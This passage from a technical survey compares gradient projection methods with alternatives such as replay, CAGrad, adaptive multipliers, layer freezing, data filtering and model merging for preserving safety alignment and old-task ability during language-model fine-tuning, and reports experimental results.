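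The cosine between the two gradients quickly settled near zero, while the lengths of both gradients stayed well above zero. Kim and colleagues prove that the relative difference between PCGrad's update and the ordinary mixture shrinks in proportion to the cosine. If the two gradients have equal length and weight, PCGrad multiplies their sum by 1 + |cos| during a conflict, so at a cosine of −0.05 the step is 5% longer in the same direction. PCGrad has much to correct only when the gradients conflict strongly, which Kim and colleagues expect early in training.

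Kim and colleagues' explanation for the falling cosine is less convincing. They approximate both losses as bowl-shaped functions with the same minimum and the same main directions of curvature. Under these assumptions the gradients never conflict, and their inner product falls only because both gradients shrink. They present this model as intuition, not as a guarantee for real networks.

The measured results also don't rule out an effect. Kim and colleagues tested PCGrad with a buffer of recent gradients, called the differences marginal and attributed them to experimental variance. Without PCGrad, the score for amount of movement was 69.6 and the score for similarity to the subject was 62.9. With eight gradients in the buffer, those scores were 50.8 and 74.3, and with four they were 70.8 and 56.2. Repeated runs would be needed to tell whether variance explains gaps this large.

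The argument is therefore best checked for each pair of objectives. If conflict fades after a few hundred steps, projection can stop there to avoid computing the second gradient. In some language models, the conflict lasts throughout training, as it did in the feed-forward layers in the PCR experiments.

### A procedure for testing projection

These studies and the failures described in earlier sections suggest seven controls. Each can reveal a drawback that a good headline score would not show.

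| Control | Hidden cost it can expose |
|---|---|
| Log the removed energy | Slower learning of the candidate objective |
| Compare with a tuned weighted sum at equal compute | Time and memory that could have bought a better trade-off |
| Compare with a random subspace of the same rank | Weaker training that looks like targeted protection |
| Compare conflict-only with always-on projection | Lost transfer between the objectives |
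| Test abilities absent from the reference data | Damage outside the protected objective |
| Report each benchmark separately | Losses that an average conceals |
| Use several seeds | Harm that a lucky run conceals |

The log of removed energy should cover all of training and each layer separately. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) reports that conflicts concentrate in a few layers, so an average over the whole model can make them look negligible. If the removed energy is close to zero everywhere, projection is unlikely to explain an improvement, and the cause may be another part of the method, such as extra training on the protected data. Logging the inner product between the optimizer's finished update and a protected gradient from fresh examples is also useful. If it is often negative, the protection is failing even though the projection is exact.

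The weighted sum should get the same total compute as projection, and that compute should include tuning. If a projection run takes 1.5 times as much compute as an ordinary run, ten projection runs use as much as 15 weighted-sum runs with different weights and learning rates. Plotting both objectives for all of these runs shows whether projection reaches a result that no weighted sum reached, or only a different point on the same curve. The comparison should count memory as well as time.

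The random-subspace control tests whether the choice of directions matters. For finished weight changes, Ponkshe and colleagues found that deleting random directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as deleting alignment directions. This control is not very informative when a method removes only one direction at a time, because a single random direction among a billion weights contains about a billionth of the gradient's energy. A better comparison in that case is to shorten the candidate's update until it loses the same first-order progress. If projection removes 20% of the gradient's energy, the matching factor is 0.8. The update has to be multiplied by this factor after Adam's rescaling, which would otherwise cancel it.

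A comparison of conflict-only and always-on projection should keep the protected gradient and everything else the same. Yu and colleagues ran this comparison for CORD, and the two versions differed by almost 20 points in one setting and by less than 1 in another. Testing one setting is therefore not enough to show that deleting the aligned component is harmless.

Tests of other abilities work best if researchers choose them before training, so that the results cannot influence the choice. For safety training, the tests should cover factual recall, instruction-following and harmless requests that look suspicious. For unlearning, they should cover subjects close to the forgotten one, and researchers should also retrain the model briefly to see whether the forgotten knowledge returns.

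Separate scores matter because an average depends on how its parts are weighted. One factual-recall test accounted for 7.5 of the 8.8 points that OGPSA added to Qwen's average gain. In the translation experiments, changing the relative importance of French and Chinese changed which specialized method ranked first.

The number of seeds needed depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. With the spread of 0.037 from the audit, they would need about 24 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03 at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 600 runs per method to detect a difference of 0.006, the gap between PCGrad and plain addition.

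## Alternatives that train on both objectives

Projection uses the protected objective to decide what to remove from an update, but a model can also train on that objective directly. The simplest way is to minimize a weighted sum of the two losses, which often performs as well as projection once researchers tune the weights. Other methods set the balance automatically, and some limit damage to the protected objective by training only part of the model or using only part of the data.

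### What replay gets from stored examples

While a network learns its t-th task, replay can give every task an equal share of the update:

m = (1/t)b + (1 − 1/t)a

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* argues that GEM wastes most of its memory because it uses the stored examples only to constrain the gradient on the new task. In later experiments, overfitting to these examples did less harm than Lopez-Paz and Ranzato feared, and replay, which trains on the stored examples directly, consistently reached higher final accuracy than GEM or A-GEM.

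Hu and colleagues found that even 0.5% of old data reduced forgetting in language models. In the OGPSA comparison, however, a larger share of general data diluted the safety training.

Replay also suffers from the stability gap, in which accuracy on the old tasks drops sharply when a new task begins and then partly recovers. Final scores do not show this drop. It occurs even when the memory holds all the old data, so a larger memory cannot remove it. The likely cause, according to *Layerwise Proximal Replay* (Yoo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is that the network has already learned the old examples fairly well, so the new ones contribute most of the loss and dominate the first updates.

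### Adding projection to replay

If the new gradient dominates at the start of a task, projection might prevent the drop. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* tested this by applying the projection rules of A-GEM and GEM to the mixed gradient m instead of to b. The researchers fixed the design before they saw any results. The table shows average percentage accuracy after the last task.

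| Benchmark | Replay | Replay with A-GEM | Replay with GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 91.9 | 91.8 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100, same categories in every task | 48.6 | 48.6 | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes in every task | 22.8 | 22.4 | 7.1 |
| miniImageNet, new classes in every task | 16.9 | 16.9 | 4.7 |

A-GEM's rule made almost no difference, and the formula for m suggests why. The mixed gradient conflicts with a only if

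⟨a, b⟩ < −(t − 1)‖a‖²

In the worked example, with a = (3, 4) and b = (1, −2), the inner product is −5 and ‖a‖² is 25, so A-GEM would not project even on the second task. If the cosine between the gradients is −0.1, A-GEM projects on the second task only when b is more than ten times as long as a, and on the fifth only when b is more than 40 times as long. In a version of the CIFAR-100 experiment with one pass through the data, A-GEM never projected.

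When A-GEM does project m, it removes everything along a, including the part that replay added. This leaves b̃/t, a shorter version of A-GEM's ordinary update. SafeGrad keeps the replay part by projecting b first and then adding a.

GEM's rule, which intervenes more often, improved the digit results slightly but cut accuracy on the miniImageNet photographs from 28.1% to 3.3%, even with all the old data in memory. Training also took about four times as long with GEM, at 252 seconds compared with 59 for replay alone and 62 for replay with A-GEM. Adding A-GEM to two stronger replay methods did not consistently help. These were small image networks, so the results may not carry over to language models, but they give little reason to expect that combining replay with gradient projection will automatically improve results.

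### Why subspace projection deletes the replay gradient

Replay fits even less well with methods such as GPM that protect a subspace of layer inputs. Yoo and colleagues prove that these methods delete almost all of the replay gradient. For a linear layer, that gradient is a sum over the stored examples:

G = Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ

Split each input xᵢ into a part inside the protected subspace and a remainder rᵢ. Projection deletes the first part and leaves

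Σᵢ δᵢrᵢᵀ

With ε = 0.95, GPM chooses its subspace so that at most 5% of the squared length of the inputs it processed lies outside the subspace. Projection would therefore remove most of what old examples contribute, so training on them would achieve very little.

The proof assumes that the subspace still describes the old inputs well, which becomes less accurate as the earlier layers change. Soft projection also keeps more of the replay gradient. The proof does not apply to A-GEM, which removes only one direction and only during a conflict.

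Layerwise proximal replay (LPR) is Yoo and colleagues' alternative. It trains on new and stored examples together, but adds a penalty proportional to ‖ΔK‖² to each step, where Δ is the change in a layer's weights and K holds the layer's inputs for the stored examples. Adam-NSCL requires ΔK to be zero, while LPR only makes large changes expensive. The resulting update replaces G with

G(I + ωKKᵀ)⁻¹

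where I is the identity matrix and ω sets the strength of the penalty. If the stored inputs have an average squared component q along one of their main directions, a linear layer keeps a share 1/(1 + ω₀q) of the gradient there, where ω₀ is ω multiplied by the number of inputs. With ω₀ = 4, LPR keeps 2% of the gradient where q is 10, 20% where q is 1 and 71% where q is 0.1. No direction closes completely, so the network can still correct its mistakes on old examples.

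The table compares LPR with ordinary replay on three streams of images that arrive in small batches. The figures are final percentage accuracy.

| Benchmark | Limited memory, replay → LPR | All old data stored, replay → LPR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 29.4 → 33.3 | 35.4 → 42.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 21.9 → 23.1 | 36.7 → 36.9 |
| CLEAR (photographs that change over time) | 68.4 → 68.6 | 71.8 → 74.1 |

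LPR gained 7 points on CIFAR-100 even with all the old data stored, so it does more than compensate for a small memory. A-GEM reached only 3.3% on the same benchmark with limited memory. Yoo and colleagues attribute the low score to underfitting, since the network sees each new example only briefly and A-GEM never trains on the old ones.

Measurements during training support the explanation for LPR's advantage. When the task changed, LPR shortened the gradient from new data to about a third of its length. It shortened the gradient from stored data to a little over half its length, as it had before the change. Lowering the learning rate alone did not make the network's internal representations as stable as LPR did.

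LPR is slower than replay because it has to recompute and invert a matrix for each layer. A CIFAR-100 run took 28 minutes with LPR and 7 with replay. Updating the matrices less often and from fewer examples cut LPR's time to 9 minutes, and accuracy was still 32.7%.

### Giving both objectives progress

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) looks for an update that helps whichever objective is doing worse. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, the method starts from the average gradient g₀ and searches nearby for the update d with the best worst case:

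maximize the smaller of ⟨a, d⟩ and ⟨b, d⟩, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

The constant c limits how far the update can be from the average gradient, g₀. In the worked example, g₀ is (2, 1), which lowers the first loss at a rate of 10 and leaves the second unchanged. With c = 0.5, CAGrad's update is (2.5, 0), which lowers the first loss at a rate of 7.5 and the second at a rate of 2.5.

For any c below 1 and a small enough learning rate, CAGrad converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero. It therefore minimizes the same loss as plain averaging and changes only the path taken during training. PCGrad, by contrast, can stop at any point where no small step would improve both objectives.

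CAGrad can still raise one of the losses. Suppose the gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 1), with c = 0.2. Plain averaging raises the second loss at a rate of 1, and CAGrad raises it at about 0.55. Someone who cannot accept any increase in a given loss would need a larger c or a separate constraint.

On three tasks using indoor photographs, CAGrad's results were on average 0.2% worse than those of a separate network for each task, compared with 4.0% for PCGrad and 5.6% for equal loss weights. Most of the improvement was in estimating surface orientation, which the other two methods undertrained. CAGrad also learned 83% of ten simulated robot tasks, compared with 72% for PCGrad, but the difference was only 2 percentage points with 50 tasks. The photograph experiments used equal loss weights, so they do not show whether CAGrad beats a tuned weighted sum.

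CAGrad needs a backward pass for each task. A faster version computes separate gradients for only some of the tasks at each step. It ran twice as fast as PCGrad on 10 tasks and five times as fast on 50, with success rates within 2 points of full CAGrad.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* adapts CAGrad to language models in a method called RACO. Users can give the objectives unequal weights, such as 0.8 and 0.2, but CAGrad's correction may then favour the less important objective too strongly. RACO therefore caps each gradient's coefficient in the correction at the user's weight for that objective. With the weights above, coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7 become 0.3 and 0.2, so the second gradient's share falls from 70% to 40%. RACO then rescales the correction to its original length, so the cap changes only its direction. The cap has no effect when the correction consists of the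 second gradient alone, because the rescaling reverses it.

RACO was most useful when the weights were very unequal. In one summarization dataset, the better summary was longer in 60% of pairs, so quality and brevity often conflicted. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, every method improved the quality measure for Llama 3.1 8B, but only RACO also improved brevity.

The safety results are less clear. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, RACO's answers were slightly less harmless than those of competing methods but much more helpful. A GPT-5.1 judge instructed to put harmlessness first preferred RACO in 53% to 77% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, and in 47% to 71% when the weights were equal. Developers who give safety strict priority might not want to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness. They would also have to tune c, whose best value ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 across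 the models tested.

### Adjusting a multiplier during training

Another approach sets a limit τ on the protected loss Lₚ and trains on the candidate loss plus λLₚ. The multiplier λ changes after every step:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(Lₚ − τ))

λ grows and strengthens protection while the protected loss is above the limit, and shrinks, eventually to zero, while the loss is below it. The constant α sets how fast λ changes.

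A multiplier depends on the measured protected loss, whereas GEM checks each gradient, so the multiplier also responds when curvature, noise or the Adam optimizer raises that loss. It also allows the protected loss to rise as long as it stays below the limit, which leaves the candidate objective more freedom.

The drawback is that the correction takes time to build up. In the worked example, λ has to reach 0.2 before the protected loss stops rising. If λ starts at zero, α is 1 and the loss is 0.05 above the limit, λ grows by only 0.05 in the first step. Projection applies the full correction immediately. A larger α shortens the delay but can make λ overshoot and oscillate.

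Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, trains language models by reinforcement learning, using a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. A multiplier increases the weight on harm when the average harm score is too high. Rare but serious failures can still occur while the average is acceptable, and the constraint depends on the cost model scoring harm accurately.

The evidence on how multipliers compare with projection is inconclusive. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* suggests them as a possible replacement for GEM's projection but does not test them. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a gradient-based method to balance the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and reports strong results on helpfulness and harmlessness. These results support adaptive balancing in general more than they support this particular update rule.

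### Freezing the lower layers

A model can get worse at an old task without losing the knowledge that task requires. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed this with invented biographies. They trained a language model on facts about 100,000 people and then on questions about those people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

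Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken after the first 150 steps of the new task, and to 96% for copies taken after the whole task. The model still contained the facts but no longer used them correctly to answer the old questions.

The early damage came mainly from changes in the lower layers, which process the input first. Zheng and colleagues therefore froze these layers, along with the input embeddings that represent words as vectors. The table compares freezing with other methods.

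| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Gradient projection, best version | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Replay of generated examples | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting early weight changes | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay with 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

Freezing was the best method that needed no old data, but real replay was far better. The projection result is weak evidence about GPM or A-GEM, because the version tested removed an average direction of early damage, computed from ten trial runs. The direction varied between runs (average cosine 0.4), so a fixed average could not block it reliably.

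The right number of frozen layers depends on how much the model has to learn. On a sequence of eight instruction tasks, freezing three layers raised the average score from 47.4 to 53.2. On a series of factual edits, freezing three layers lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%, while freezing one layer after the first task raised it to 70.9%. Learning new facts and formats seems to require updating more of the lower layers.

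In one test, ten examples that trained Llama 2 7B Chat to adopt an obedient identity raised its jailbreak rate to 99.8% when no layers were frozen. The rate was 79.6% with three layers frozen and 1.2% with six. Zheng and colleagues do not present freezing as a defence against attackers, who could unfreeze the layers if they had access to the weights.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave out the examples that do the most damage instead of changing the gradient. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless examples with unusually large gradients reduced safety the most. Many of these paired a question with a very short answer, where the model would normally have given a longer one.

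The filter needs no safety data. It first discards examples whose losses are more than one standard deviation from the batch average, then computes a gradient for each remaining example. The model trains only on the examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median, which make up 20% of the original batch.

The next table shows average results for three models as they learned general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then accuracy on the last three tasks, both in percent.

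| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 / 59.1 | 44.2 / 46.5 | 16.6 / 54.2 |
| Random selection | 31.1 / 58.9 | 31.9 / 46.8 | 11.8 / 55.0 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 / 55.7 | 23.3 / 47.9 | 6.8 / 58.8 |
| Gradient filter | 10.2 / 60.9 | 18.3 / 46.4 | 6.0 / 58.1 |

The filter made all three models safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, without a clear loss of task accuracy. Random selection also improved safety, so part of the benefit comes from using fewer examples. O-LoRA, which keeps new adapters perpendicular to old ones, was nearly as safe as the filter and had slightly better task accuracy on two models. Attack success varied widely between training stages, so the ranking of the filter and O-LoRA is uncertain.

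Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients reduced attack success further, to between 3.0% and 13.3%, but it also lowered task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with the standard filter. The examples most informative for the new task can apparently be among the most damaging to safety.

Bach and colleagues also tried clipping, which shortens long gradients instead of discarding examples. It lowered attack success on Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%. They conclude that the choice of examples matters more than gradient length alone. However, they trained with AdamW, which can cancel much of the effect of a steady reduction in gradient length, so this test is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it appears. Short answers may also have distorted the safety scores, as they did in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments.

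The filter adds 51% to the computation. Deleting examples can also remove information about how to balance the objectives. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a user asking how to build a phishing website. An answer that refuses and offers legitimate help scores about 17 points higher on helpfulness and about 6 points lower on harmlessness than one that only refuses. A filter that drops every pair whose answers rank differently on the two scores would discard this useful comparison along with uninformative ones.

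### Merging models after training

Merging combines the weights of models trained for different objectives. If θ₀ is the original model and θ₁ and θ₂ are two fine-tuned versions, a simple merge is

θ₀ + u(θ₁ − θ₀) + v(θ₂ − θ₀)

where u and v set the strength of each change. Developers can try many mixtures without retraining and need no old data for the merge itself, although they need test data to choose between mixtures.

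The method works well when the weights between the two models also perform well. For two bowl-shaped losses with the same curvature, averaging the best weights for each minimizes their average loss, but this is not guaranteed for neural networks. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* cites evidence that a straight path with low old-task loss often connects an old solution to one found by joint training or replay, but this evidence does not cover a model trained only on the new task.

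In the biography experiments, Zheng and colleagues tried to undo the early damage by subtracting part of the weight change from the first epochs of the new task. This raised accuracy on the old questions to 30.8%, but accuracy on the new ones fell to 95.8%. When they required at least 99% on the new questions, the best result on the old ones was 22.6%. They found no point along the path of ordinary fine-tuning that was good at both. They tested only one form of merging, so the result is not evidence against merging models from separate training runs.

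### Training on the model's own answers

Supervised fine-tuning can push a model towards answers it would almost never give. On-policy training instead uses answers that the current model generates. Examples include reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, and on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores the answers.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 30% and 0.1%. Supervised training on the second answer requires a large change in the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning rewards both answers, but the model produces the first 300 times as often, so training mostly strengthens something the model already does. Smaller changes in behaviour should leave more of its other abilities intact. The results of Bach and colleagues fit this explanation, because the training examples that did the most damage had answers unlike the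 model's own.

The safety-training results are mixed for GRPO, which trains on answers generated by the current model. It preserved general ability without projection in the *PolicyAlign* comparison, but not in the ablation where Niu and colleagues removed the penalty for drift. Generating the training answers with the current model is therefore not enough on its own to preserve general ability.

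On-policy training needs a reliable reward or a capable teacher, and generating answers takes extra computation. It is also slow to teach behaviour that the model almost never produces.

### Choosing between the alternatives

The effects in the table are typical results from the experiments above or, where direct evidence is limited, what the method should do in principle.

| Method | Data needed | Effect on protected objective | Effect on candidate objective | Main weakness |
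|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old or general examples | Continues to train it | Gets a smaller share of training | Temporary forgetting, diluted new signal |
| Replay with projection | Old examples | Little change with A-GEM, unstable with GEM | Little change with A-GEM, unstable with GEM | Can delete the replay gradient |
| Layerwise proximal replay | Old examples | More stable and often more accurate | Slower at first, with better overall accuracy | Longer training |
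| CAGrad and RACO | Data for both objectives throughout | Often improves, without a guarantee | Often improves | Separate gradients, sensitivity to c |
| Adaptive multiplier | A measure of the protected loss | Should stay near the chosen limit | Should learn as much as the limit allows | Delayed or oscillating protection |
| Freezing lower layers | New data only | Partly preserved | Learns well if the task needs few new facts or formats | Too many frozen layers prevent learning |
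| Gradient filter | New data only | Much less erosion of safety | About the same accuracy | Discarded examples, 51% more computation |
| Merging | Old and new weights, test data | Partial recovery in the biography test | Fell as recovery increased | A good mixture may not exist |
| On-policy training | Prompts and a reward or teacher | Often well preserved | Improves mainly on behaviour the model already shows | Cost of generation, reliance on the reward |
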